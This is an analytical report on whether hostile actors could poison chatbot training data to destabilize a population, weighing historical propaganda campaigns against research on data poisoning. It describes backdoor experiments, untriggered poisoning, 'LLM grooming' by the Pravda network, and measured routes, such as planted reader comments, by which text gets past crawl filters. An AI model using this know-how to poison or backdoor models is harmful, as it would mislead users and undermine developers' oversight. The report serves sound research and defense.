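# Could Adversaries Poison Chatbot Training to Destabilize a Population?

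## The claim and how chatbots learn

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), statistical systems that learn language, and most of what they appear to know, from an enormous collection of text. Developers take most of that text from the public web, where anyone can publish, including people with their own agendas. Computer scientists call it data poisoning when someone deliberately places material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves.

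The claim about whole populations goes much further. The claim is that a hostile state or group could publish text that developers would collect without knowing what it was. A popular chatbot would learn from this text and then mislead, frighten or delude so many users that their society could no longer work properly. The users would suspect nothing, and the developer would find out too late.

Few people have made the whole claim, but serious institutions have made parts of it. *Manipulating Minds* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, comes closest, as it examines whether an adversary could induce psychosis at scale. According to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*, the RAND researchers thought mass delusion far less likely than an attack on particular officials. The US standards agency, NIST, treats poisoning as an established class of attack, but it focuses on the security of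 computer systems and lists harms such as insecure code. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes "influence at scale" among the risks it ranks. It also includes a comment that such techniques could "puppeteer the emotions and thoughts of vast swathes of a country", but the comment doesn't explain how.

There is also some stated intent to influence chatbot training. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, telling a conference there that the more diverse the published information is, the more "it influences the training and the future AI". Intent does not establish success, and an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) raised the question of whether Russia is succeeding or the public is "in the middle of a moral panic".

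### Where an answer comes from

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which apple is best for a pie. At least four things shape the reply, and an outsider can influence some of them much more easily than others.

The first stage, pretraining, is the largest. The model works through text drawn mostly from web pages and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes a little more likely next time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks of this kind, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. That is too much text for anyone to read and check. The recipes and gardening columns in it together make "Granny Smith" a likely continuation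 of a sentence about pie apples and "Red Delicious" a less likely one, but one recipe page normally makes almost no difference.

A model that has only been pretrained might follow the pie question with another question, as a page of cookery queries would. Fine-tuning, which is later training on smaller, chosen data, turns it into an assistant that answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. Then people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which they would prefer, and further training pushed the first model toward answers that the second would score highly. Fine-tuning is why the chatbot names two or three apples, explains that tart ones hold their shape, and stops. Developers also use this stage to curb harmful or unwanted output, which makes it an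 obstacle to a poisoner.

Next, the operator (the company offering the chatbot) adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. NIST's example begins by telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant. A supermarket might tell its chatbot to recommend only fruit that the shop sells, and the customer with the pie would get a narrower answer without knowing why. An outsider who publishes web pages does not help write these instructions.

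The last way a chatbot gets information is web retrieval, which means searching the live web while it answers. The system fetches a few pages and adds their text to the question, and the model writes its reply from both. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. If a local paper reported this morning that frost had ruined the Bramley crop, the chatbot can mention it even though its training ended months ago. If the report was false, the chatbot may repeat it without anyone having poisoned its training.

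The distinction between retrieval and training affects how a problem can be fixed. An operator can block a bad website from search immediately. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), says that the only fix for material already in the weights is to retrain the model in full, at great expense. This is probably too strong, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken what pretraining put in, but such material is still harder to remove than a search result. The distinction also matters for interpreting evidence. A user who sees the chatbot recommend Red Delicious cannot tell whether the advice came from pretraining, fine-tuning, the shop's instructions or a page it had just retrieved. Even a journalist who collects a hundred such answers would need further tests to find out. DFRLab describes the earlier investigations of Russian propaganda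 in chatbots as findings about retrieval.

### Poisoning, backdoors and grooming

Data poisoning is older than chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first demonstration on a modern neural network used doctored pictures of stop signs to teach an image classifier to misread the signs. In a harmless version for text, a prankster might publish web pages about a made-up apple, hoping that a future chatbot will recommend it for pies.

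The term does not cover two related cases. Fendley and colleagues distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished, corrupted model. It also excludes a developer slanting its own product, which requires no poisoning. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The paper raises the concern that chatbots could sway opinion at scale once they become the main way people get information. That concern applies to outsiders too, but an outsider must first find a way to influence the model.

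A backdoor is behavior taught by poisoning that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The AI company Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used a small number of documents to train models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a set phrase. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. This makes backdoors hard to find, but also a poor fit for the claim about populations, because people asking ordinary questions have no reason to type the trigger.

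Untriggered poisoning changes a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions, with no special cue needed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text that included praise for one of two competing companies, such as one carmaker over its rival, and found that the models favored the praised company. The claim examined here depends on untriggered poisoning, but Fendley and colleagues note that most published attacks use triggers. Readers who see an alarming result about poisoning should therefore check whether the attack needs a trigger.

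LLM grooming means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models learn it or find it when they search. The term comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, was trying to explain the Pravda network, a large set of websites that copy and machine-translate pro-Kremlin material. The sites had no search function and barely scrolled, and the one aimed at the United States drew 955 visits in December 2024. The researchers inferred that the sites were meant for software rather than people. That inference is reasonable but unproven, and they left room for other motives, such as saturating the internet. They said malign intent separates grooming from search engine optimization, the practice of making pages easy for search engines to find. Apple growers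 who filled the web with thousands of near-identical pages praising their own variety would be using the same technique without that intent.

The term "grooming" refers to what a publisher does, whether or not a model learns from it. DFRLab cautions that even when a page appears in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, this does not show that any given model trained on that page.

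### Four outcomes

"Mass psychological destabilization" could mean almost anything from a mistaken idea about a treaty to an outbreak of psychosis. The term is best reserved for lasting false belief, collapse of trust, severe distress or delusion in enough people to impair a society. Evidence for one of these four outcomes does little to establish the others.

The mildest effect is a false belief about a single matter, such as whether an event happened or what a law contains. The natural test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to a slanted or an unslanted version of the same chatbot and asks what they believe before, after, and again some weeks later. Part of this is already measured routinely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines manipulation by the shift in opinion that a model causes through dialogue, and scores leading models on the size of that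 shift. Finding out whether the new opinion lasts a month requires a second measurement.

People can lose trust in general without coming to believe any particular falsehood. They stop believing courts, newspapers, doctors or election officials, and perhaps one another. Surveys that repeat the same questions over years can detect this, but trust falls for many reasons, so a decline alone would prove very little about chatbots. It would be better evidence if trust fell faster among people exposed to the poisoned chatbot than among similar people who were not. The surveys would also have to measure trust in more than chatbots, because it is sensible to trust a chatbot less after learning that propagandists have tampered with it.

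Acute distress means panic, dread or sleeplessness lasting hours to weeks. It would show up soon after exposure in emergency department visits, crisis line calls and standard symptom questionnaires, and it would be more common among people who were exposed. Even brief distress can do damage if it comes during a war or an epidemic.

A delusion is a false belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence, and a clinician has to establish that someone has one. Someone who was misinformed by a chatbot but would change their mind on seeing a correction is not deluded. The term AI-associated delusion covers false, fixed beliefs that form or worsen during chatbot use. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. Evidence would have to include clinical assessment, some record of the person's earlier health, and a comparison of rates between users and non-users, which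 case reports alone cannot provide.

There is no agreed threshold for how many people must be affected before it counts as "mass", and the same threshold could hardly apply to all four. If one adult in a hundred became newly psychotic, no country's psychiatric wards could cope, whereas nobody would notice if the same number held a wrong belief about a trade treaty.

### The chain

For poisoned training data to produce any of these outcomes across a population, six things have to go right for the attacker:

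1. The text gets in. A developer collects it, and the filters that remove junk and duplicates leave it in place.
2. It survives training. The effect is still there after fine-tuning.
3. It alters ordinary answers, to questions that people really ask.
4. It reaches many people, through a chatbot that many of them use for those questions.
5. It changes their minds, and lastingly.
6. Nobody stops it in time, whether the developer, outside researchers or the users themselves.

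Graf and colleagues use this kind of reasoning for the first condition alone. "A chain of conditions must be met", they write, before a planted text enters a training collection, and they estimate its chance of inclusion by multiplying the chances of the separate steps. The same arithmetic extends to the whole attack. Let each probability be the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones do. Then

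P(success) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

No factor can be greater than one, so the product can never exceed its smallest factor. To use invented numbers, if each of the six conditions had a 50 percent chance of being met, the attack would succeed about once in 64 tries. If five had a 90 percent chance and the sixth had a 1 percent chance, the attack would have about a 0.6 percent chance of success, and making the first five certain would raise that only to 1 percent. An attacker therefore has to solve even the hardest step, since a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

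This is why a striking result about a single link settles little. Anthropic's researchers make a similar point about their own experiment. They note that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, and that they must also design attacks that survive later training. Graf and colleagues report suggestive evidence on this second problem. The share of the planted preference that remained after fine-tuning fell from about 40 percent in their smallest model to under 15 percent in one about ten times larger. Both models were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, so the trend may not continue.

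Multiplying the probabilities is a simplification. Most of the conditions can be partly met, so an attack could shift a few answers for some users. The probabilities also apply to one campaign as a whole, and a patient state can try again with every new generation of models. Web retrieval can bypass the first two conditions, because a page that a chatbot finds by searching doesn't have to enter training. But this makes the sixth condition harder to meet, since an operator who spots the site can block it the same day.

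The fifth condition has little to do with computers. Governments and armies tried to change the minds of distant populations long before chatbots existed, and they sometimes measured the results.

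## Past psychological warfare and its measured effects

Psychological warfare is the use of messages, rumors or threats to change how an opponent's people feel, think or act. Its practitioners have left many plans and boasts but few measurements of its effects. Five cases have enough evidence to compare. Four were deliberate campaigns, and the fifth was an accidental false missile warning in Hawaii. The Hawaii case is included because a single false message frightened a large population, and researchers could check what many of the same people had been writing in the weeks before.

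### East Germany's campaign against dissidents

In the mid-1970s, Western observers were watching East Germany's rulers more closely than before. The rulers intended to keep persecuting their opponents but wanted the persecution to look less public and less brutal, according to *Zersetzung* (2024) by LAkD, the Brandenburg state commissioner for the legacy of the dictatorship. The Stasi, the country's secret police, adapted its methods in Directive 1/76, translated as Mielke (1976), *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”*. Officers were to make more use of *Zersetzung* ("decomposition" or "corrosion") to splinter, paralyze, disorganize and isolate people the Stasi classed as "hostile-negative", until they gave up their opposition or at least reduced it.

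The Stasi worked through the target's own surroundings rather than through broadcasts. A case usually began with hints that someone had broken East German law. Officers then looked into the person's family, friends and colleagues and drew up a plan of measures, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. They typically spread rumors and arranged setbacks at work. Under the directive, officers were also to provoke and deepen differences among opponents. Targets saw a career or a friendship going wrong but could seldom prove that the state was involved.

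The practice lasted until the Stasi collapsed in the winter of 1989–90, when protesters occupied its offices. Since 1992, people have been able to read the files it kept on them, so historians can compare the officers' plan for a person with that person's own account, which is rare in this field. The files are much weaker evidence of how often the plans worked, because officers judged their own success. Nobody assessed the targets' health before an operation or followed a similar group whom the Stasi had left alone.

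Zersetzung shows that a state can do grave psychological harm to chosen individuals when it also controls their jobs, the courts and the police. Each case took officers, informers and long preparation. The purpose was nearly the opposite of mass destabilization, because the party targeted individuals to keep the population quiet.

### The Soviet story about AIDS

On July 17, 1983, the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, an outlet for disinformation from the Soviet security service, the KGB, printed an anonymous letter on its front page. The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that the Pentagon had developed the virus that causes AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army research base in Maryland, and that similar experiments in Pakistan might soon bring the disease to India. The letter had little effect, and according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), two years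 passed before anyone tried to build a campaign on the idea again.

In a telegram of September 7, 1985, reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, the KGB told Bulgarian intelligence that it wanted people abroad to believe that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had "spun out of control". A year later the Stasi told the Bulgarians that it was joining in to strengthen anti-American feeling around the world and stir up political controversy inside the United States.

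This time the story was backed by a study by Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, and his wife Lilli, also a scientist. They argued that American researchers had built HIV from two other viruses. Copies circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe, in 1986. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the historian Douglas Selvage explains that the study offered an alternative to Western scientists' correct proposal that HIV had come from African primates, which many Africans took as blame. Newspapers in Africa and India picked up the Segals' claim within weeks, and in 1987 Dan Rather reported the accusation on the *CBS Evening News* without asking the US government for a response.

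In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that "it was possible to widely disseminate this version," but the message included no figures for how many readers believed the story. Historians also disagree about who was responsible for spreading it. Selvage gives the Stasi's foreign branch a central role alongside the KGB. Geissler and Sprinkle (2016), in *Disinformation squared*, compared Stasi and Bulgarian documents with the Segals' own papers and concluded that the myth was not a Stasi success. The Stasi did not direct Segal and had trouble keeping track of him. It claimed successes it had not achieved, and once its officers did not realize that a supposed triumph had been a fiasco. Senior officers eventually found the story embarrassing. Geissler and Sprinkle also found no evidence that the KGB had steered Segal, although they could not rule it out.

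The story also had American origins. Selvage notes that in 1983 some gay Americans were already accusing their government of creating the virus. Black Americans had reason to suspect public health officials, who had studied the course of syphilis in Black sharecroppers from 1932 to 1972 without treating them effectively. Soviet propagandists cited American conspiracy theorists, who in turn began citing texts from the Soviet campaign.

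This makes the surveys hard to interpret. *Health conspiracy theories*, a review of research on such beliefs, includes surveys in which 27.8 percent of Black adults in four American cities believed a conspiracy story about the origin of AIDS in 1999–2000, and 34.1 percent in three cities did in 2003. These surveys were done more than a decade after the campaign, have no earlier figure for comparison, and cannot separate the KGB's influence from that of the syphilis study. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* reports that only 2.3 percent of the 830 adolescents questioned between 2010 and 2012 named the US government as the source of HIV, while 45 percent were unsure where it came from.

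The evidence on behavior is also mixed. Research cited by the Wilson Center links belief in AIDS conspiracy theories in the United States and South Africa with risky sex, missed testing and missed treatment. But in one study in the review, of 226 at-risk older adults, believers were more likely to take an HIV test, while those who generally mistrusted the government were less likely to.

The gravest harm connected with the story occurred in South Africa, where Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, rejected mainstream AIDS science after reading various theories online, including the Fort Detrick story. His government delayed effective drugs, and Selvage cites an estimate of up to 300,000 additional deaths. Little of this can fairly be blamed on the KGB, because Mbeki is better known for doubting that HIV causes AIDS at all. That idea came from dissident scientists in the West and is hard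 to reconcile with the claim that the virus was built as a weapon.

A working group in the Reagan administration publicized the campaign at the time, and Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's part in 1992. The historian Christopher Nehring and others later found the internal telegrams in the Bulgarian archives.

### Leaflets over Iraq

In January and February 1991, a coalition led by the United States bombed Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait for 38 days, then drove them out in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The coalition urged Iraqi soldiers to surrender or flee throughout the war. *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991* (Hosmer, 1996), a RAND study for the US Air Force, gives the fullest account. Aircraft dropped about 29 million leaflets. Voice of the Gulf, a radio station that the US military ran while posing as a local Arab broadcaster,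 transmitted 18 hours a day for 40 days, and 66 loudspeaker teams accompanied the ground troops.

Afterwards interviewers asked about 250 Iraqi prisoners what had reached them and whether it had mattered.

| | Leaflets | Radio | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encountered the messages | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| Believed them | 88% | 46% | 18% |
| Said they influenced surrender or desertion | 70% | 34% | 16% |

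Few propaganda campaigns have figures this good. Hosmer nonetheless advises caution, because the prisoners came mostly from front-line infantry divisions, where leaflets were dropped most heavily. The prisoners had also given up and were being questioned by the army that held them. Iraqis who read a leaflet and kept fighting, or walked home, were much less likely to be in the sample.

The operators claimed much more than the survey supports. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, written from their side, credits the messages with persuading about 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert and more than 87,000 men to surrender. This attributes nearly all the desertions and surrenders to the leaflets. Hosmer estimates that at least 160,000 Iraqis deserted before the ground attack, of at most 400,000 deployed. But the coalition never told soldiers to go home in its leaflets. When the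 leaflets named a destination, it was the Saudi border, and only several thousand men went there before the ground war, so most deserters were doing something the coalition had not asked them to do.

Earlier wars suggest that the leaflets had even less effect. American forces dropped about 670 million leaflets in a typical seven weeks of the Vietnam War, more than twenty times the Gulf figure, yet few North Vietnamese or Viet Cong regulars surrendered. Hosmer judges the earlier messages competent too. He compared five periods of fighting in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, and found that an army collapsed in three of them. This happened when sustained attack had worn troops down, food had run short, and a ground offensive followed before morale could recover. Neither the number nor the quality of the leaflets explained which armies collapsed.

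Even the bombing may get too much credit. In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller argues that the Iraqis had largely lost the will to fight before the bombing began. Hosmer gives the air campaign a larger role but agrees that morale was poor from the start. Many of the soldiers had already fought Iran for eight years and saw no good reason to die for Kuwait.

The leaflets probably helped men who already wanted to stop fighting to do so safely. Invitations that promised food and decent treatment worked better than threats of annihilation. The threats that did persuade worked because they came true. Leaflets told particular divisions that heavy bombers would strike the next day, and the bombers came. According to a U.S. Air Force history, air strikes in operations between 1990 and 2002 likewise verified the warnings and made later ones believable.

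### The covert campaign in the Philippines

Unlike the leaflets over Kuwait, the US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines was not meant to be recognized. The public learned of it only in June 2024, from Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, which reported that the campaign ran from the spring of 2020 until mid-2021. China had been trying to blame Washington for the pandemic while supplying the Philippines with masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first vaccine Filipinos would be able to get. The US military wanted to spoil the goodwill China was earning.

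The program used fake social media accounts posing as Filipinos, and Reuters identified at least 300 of them on X. The accounts disparaged Chinese masks and test kits, and then China's vaccine. According to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the reporter Joel Schectman, one officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." Senior American diplomats in the region had objected strongly, but the Defense Department overrode them and ran the program from its psychological operations center in Tampa, Florida.

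The investigation established who ran the campaign, why, and roughly how, but not whether it worked. The number of accounts shows how much effort went into the campaign, but nobody has shown how many Filipinos saw the posts, believed them, or turned down a vaccine because of them. The posts' effect would also be hard to separate from that of official advice, local rumor and vaccine supply, all of which were changing at the time. Health experts told Reuters that the campaign had put innocent lives at risk. This is a sound criticism of the decision to run it, but it can't be used to estimate deaths.

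### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message ended, "This is not a drill." Television and radio carried the warning too. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack and sent a live alert, according to the official inquiry recounted in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019). The agency had no procedure for an all clear and took 38 minutes to send a correction.

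Hawaii's false missile alert allowed the psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver to study a real population that briefly expected to die. They collected 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who followed Hawaiian organizations, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it, and checked each tweet for 114 words associated with anxiety, such as "afraid" or "worried". The share of tweets containing at least one of these words had hovered around 3 percent a day and jumped to about 8 percent on the day of the alert, according to Warren (2019), in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*. During the 38 minutes before the all clear, it rose by about 3.4 percent every 15 minutes, and it then took about two days to settle. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* quotes Silver as surprised that anxiety persisted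 after official corrections, which some people did not know whether to believe.

The most widely reported result came from Jones and Silver's sorting of users by how anxious their tweets had been before the alert. Medical Xpress' *Missile strike false alarm most stressful for less anxious Hawaiians, study finds* (2019) reports that the calmest group took 41 hours to stabilize and settled at an anxiety level 2.5 percent higher than before, whereas the most anxious group stabilized almost at once and ended up 10.5 percent lower. Silver suggested that a brush with death had put everyday worries into perspective. Chance could also explain at least part of the change. The calmest group had used no anxiety words for six weeks, so their score could only rise. People selected for an unusually anxious six weeks will tend to look calmer in the next three even without an alert, an effect called regression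 to the mean. Regression to the mean does not explain the spike on the day itself, which is far too large and too well timed to result from how users were sorted.

Tweets are also an imperfect guide to how people felt, because Twitter's users were not typical of Hawaii's population and people taking shelter may not have been posting. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey of residents which found that most people neither panicked nor took shelter immediately, but looked for confirmation in the news, on social media and from one another. Some said afterwards that they no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency, and Murthy and colleagues found the same mistrust in tweets sent after the correction. Yet respondents expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings, so the damage to trust was fairly specific. Fear also had some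 useful effects. *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert*, by Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues (2019), surveyed 209 adults on Oahu and found that those made most anxious by the event were more likely to draw up and practice an emergency plan. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample, which limits how far the result generalizes.

### What the effective cases shared

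People's existing trust in a channel seems to have mattered in several of these cases. Hawaiians received the false alert from the same system that warned them about real dangers. In the prisoner survey, 90 percent of the Iraqis called Radio Baghdad neither reliable nor believable, which left an opening for foreign stations. The prisoners ranked Voice of the Gulf just behind the BBC and Radio Monte Carlo. The AIDS story barely spread as an anonymous letter in 1983 but spread widely in 1986, once it came from a scientist. That comparison is loose, since AIDS itself was far more frightening by then.

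Each campaign also drew on a fear or grievance that its target already had. This probably helps, but it explains little about why some campaigns succeeded, because almost every population has fears and grievances, including the audiences of failed campaigns.

The evidence for the role of physical force is better, because Hosmer looked at armies that held together as well as armies that collapsed. Without that comparison, the Gulf leaflets would look decisive. Zersetzung also had the power of a police state behind it. The false alert frightened people without force because they believed a missile was coming, but the fear did not last once none arrived. The AIDS story lasted for decades without force. It was a claim about the past, so no event could plainly refute it, and people could believe it without having to act.

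The campaigns against individuals and soldiers stood out for their close knowledge of the target. The Stasi studied a person's friends and colleagues before acting against that person. Coalition planners questioned Iraqi deserters about life in the trenches. They also had Saudi authorities check the wording of the leaflets and Arab illustrators draw many of them. A planted web page could reach people through a chatbot they trust and play on fears they already have. But its author cannot back the message with bombing, as the coalition did, and must write the same text for every reader.

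None of the five cases destabilized a whole population. The Hawaii case comes closest in acute distress, which was widespread but faded within days for most people. The AIDS campaign comes closest in lasting false belief, though how much of that belief it caused is unknown. In Iraq, the army collapsed. Coalition planners had hoped that bombing might also bring about a coup or a popular uprising, but neither happened before the cease-fire. The later Shia and Kurdish revolts followed a crushing military defeat, and Saddam Hussein's forces put them down.

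### What might have gone unseen

Five known cases are a poor sample of what governments have tried, and the most successful operation of the last fifty years might be one that nobody has heard of. No outside researcher has had access to the archive of the KGB's foreign intelligence service. The Stasi's foreign branch destroyed about 90 percent of its records in 1989 and 1990, including the file on the AIDS operation. The American campaign in the Philippines stayed out of the news for about three years after it ended, in a country with an active press.

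This objection is strongest against any claim to know how often such campaigns occur or succeed. It is weaker against the conclusion that none has destabilized a society, because the results would be visible even if the campaign stayed secret. If large numbers of people had become delusional or too frightened to work, hospitals and employers would have noticed, even if they blamed the wrong cause. The surviving records do not point to a hidden success either. Intelligence officers have every reason to exaggerate when they report to allies and superiors, yet when the KGB boasted privately to the Bulgarians about its AIDS story, it claimed only that the story had spread.

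Slow effects are harder to rule out. Suppose that years of propaganda lowered trust in the courts from 50 percent of adults to 49. In a country with 50 million adults, half a million people would have changed their minds. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect this change because its margin of error is about three percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need to survey about 39,000 people who had been exposed to the propaganda and 39,000 who had not. The second group may not exist if the campaign was national. Even if the exposed group trusted the courts less, the propaganda might have reached them because they were already distrustful.

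Most operators have avoided this problem by counting what they produced. Leaflets dropped, newspapers that picked up a story, and posts from the fake American accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency are easy to count, but they measure output rather than effects. The better evidence in these cases came from comparisons. Hosmer compared wars, and Jones and Silver compared the same users before and after an alert. A randomized experiment can show more reliably than either comparison whether a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's mind that week, but it cannot show what ten years of such conversations would do to a country.

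## How planted text gets into training data

Developers discard most of the text they collect, largely for reasons unrelated to propaganda, and planted text has to get through the same selection.

### From web page to training set

Collection begins with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Some developers run their own, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that crawls the web about once a month and shares the results for free. Its August 2026 crawl held 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). That is a sample of the web, and site owners can ask crawlers not to visit their pages.

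A saved page contains code, menus and other clutter, so an extraction program next tries to pull out the readable text. Filters then discard unwanted pages, and other programs delete duplicates. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and methods. For the language model described in its report *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute started with 104 Common Crawl releases and counted what remained after each stage.

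| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After deleting exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After deleting near copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The first filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. The language filter probably accounts for most of that loss. *FLUX* (2026) reports that in a different pipeline, run on part of a 2025 crawl, the language filter alone removed 81 percent of the text. A blocklist of unwanted domains removed only about 12,000 of more than 200 million pages.

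Two-thirds of the documents that passed Olmo 3's first filters were exact copies, many of them from repeated visits to the same page. Deleting copies makes LLM grooming less effective, because a network that posts one article on hundreds of sites gains much less from the repetition. But the software still keeps one copy of the article.

Finally, the institute sorted the surviving pages by topic and used a program to score their quality. It then favored high-scoring pages and gave science, technology and software a larger share than they have on the web. None of these steps checks facts. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a page claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter.

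The final mix contains roughly one in 80 of the original documents. A planted English page would have a better chance of being kept, because many of the removed documents were in other languages or were duplicates. Common Crawl supplied 76 percent of the tokens in the mix, and most of the rest came from academic papers and computer code.

### The first demonstration

For years, researchers studying what poisoned data could do to a model usually assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They examined ten popular image datasets and found that an outsider could have changed a small part of each. The maintainers had published lists of web addresses rather than copies of the images, so a developer might download something different from what the maintainers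 had seen. The researchers also found a related weakness in datasets that copy publicly edited sites such as Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which confirm that a downloaded file matches the one originally listed. These checks close the gap the researchers found, but they don't filter out text that was false when it was first published, such as articles on a propaganda site.

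### Estimating the odds

Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter what developers download, but did not follow the altered material through the filters. Graf and colleagues did this for text that outsiders add to pages they do not own, such as reader comments. Multiplying the three steps they measured gives the chance of inclusion:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent.

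The first number is the share of pages with reader comments in a sample of about 182,000 from Common Crawl. For the second, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of such pages and found that 71.9 percent survived text extraction. The third is the share of those that passed the filters developed for Olmo 3. Rule-based filters let through 28.8 percent, the English-language filters 40.4 percent of what was left, and the quality filter 47.1 percent of the remainder, for 5.5 percent overall.

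Pages with planted comments passed the filters at about the same rate as pages with their original comments, 7.2 percent of which passed. The researchers did not consider the difference significant. This makes sense because the filters evaluate each page as a whole and check for junk rather than deception.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison makes the threat look bigger than it is, because a campaign would reach 0.13 percent only if it tried to plant text on every page in the crawl.

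The researchers found no evidence that advertisements, which also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, could carry planted text into training data. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when someone opens the page in a browser. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a way that let the advertisements appear, some slots contained text, but none that an advertiser had written.

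The 0.13 percent figure comes from a simulation. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on them, so they could not observe how many posts moderators or spam defenses would have stopped. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. For both reasons, the first factor is probably too high. The third factor comes from a single open pipeline, and a company with stricter or looser filters would get a different number. Common Crawl is also only a stand-in for the private crawlers that large developers run. The estimate is evidence that planted text can get through, but the rate is very uncertain. It is separate from the training experiment, in which the researchers mixed the planted text directly into the data.

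Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting destroyed almost all planted gibberish and more than 90 percent of the triggers for one kind of backdoor. But about 65 percent of ordinary-looking claims that one company was better than another survived. Rewriting therefore protects best against gibberish and triggers, which are less relevant to destabilizing a population than ordinary-looking claims are.

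The researchers propose several defenses. Developers could remove comments during text extraction, or filter them separately from the main text. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different crawls to spot text that outsiders added later. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and moderate repetitive messages. Removing all comments would be simplest, but the training data would lose a good deal of ordinary human conversation. None of these defenses would stop a propagandist who publishes on his own site.

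### Propaganda in the archive and in the models

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes on its own sites. When DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language pages, it found 37 as of November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even the later figure is fewer than one in 50,000 of the pages in a single month's crawl. DFRLab calls the number "paltry" compared with the whole archive, but still expects the pages to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That could happen on a narrow subject with little other coverage, but the page count alone is not enough evidence that it will.

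A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because a developer may skip that release, block the site, or delete the page as a duplicate or as poor writing. DFRLab therefore looked for traces in a model itself. It gave the opening of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been fine-tuned, and checked whether the model continued with the original words.

One test article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model also reproduced most of a Chinese state television press release about a documentary on the Iraq War. But DFRLab could not recover anything from Reliable Russian News, part of the long-running Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl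 held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

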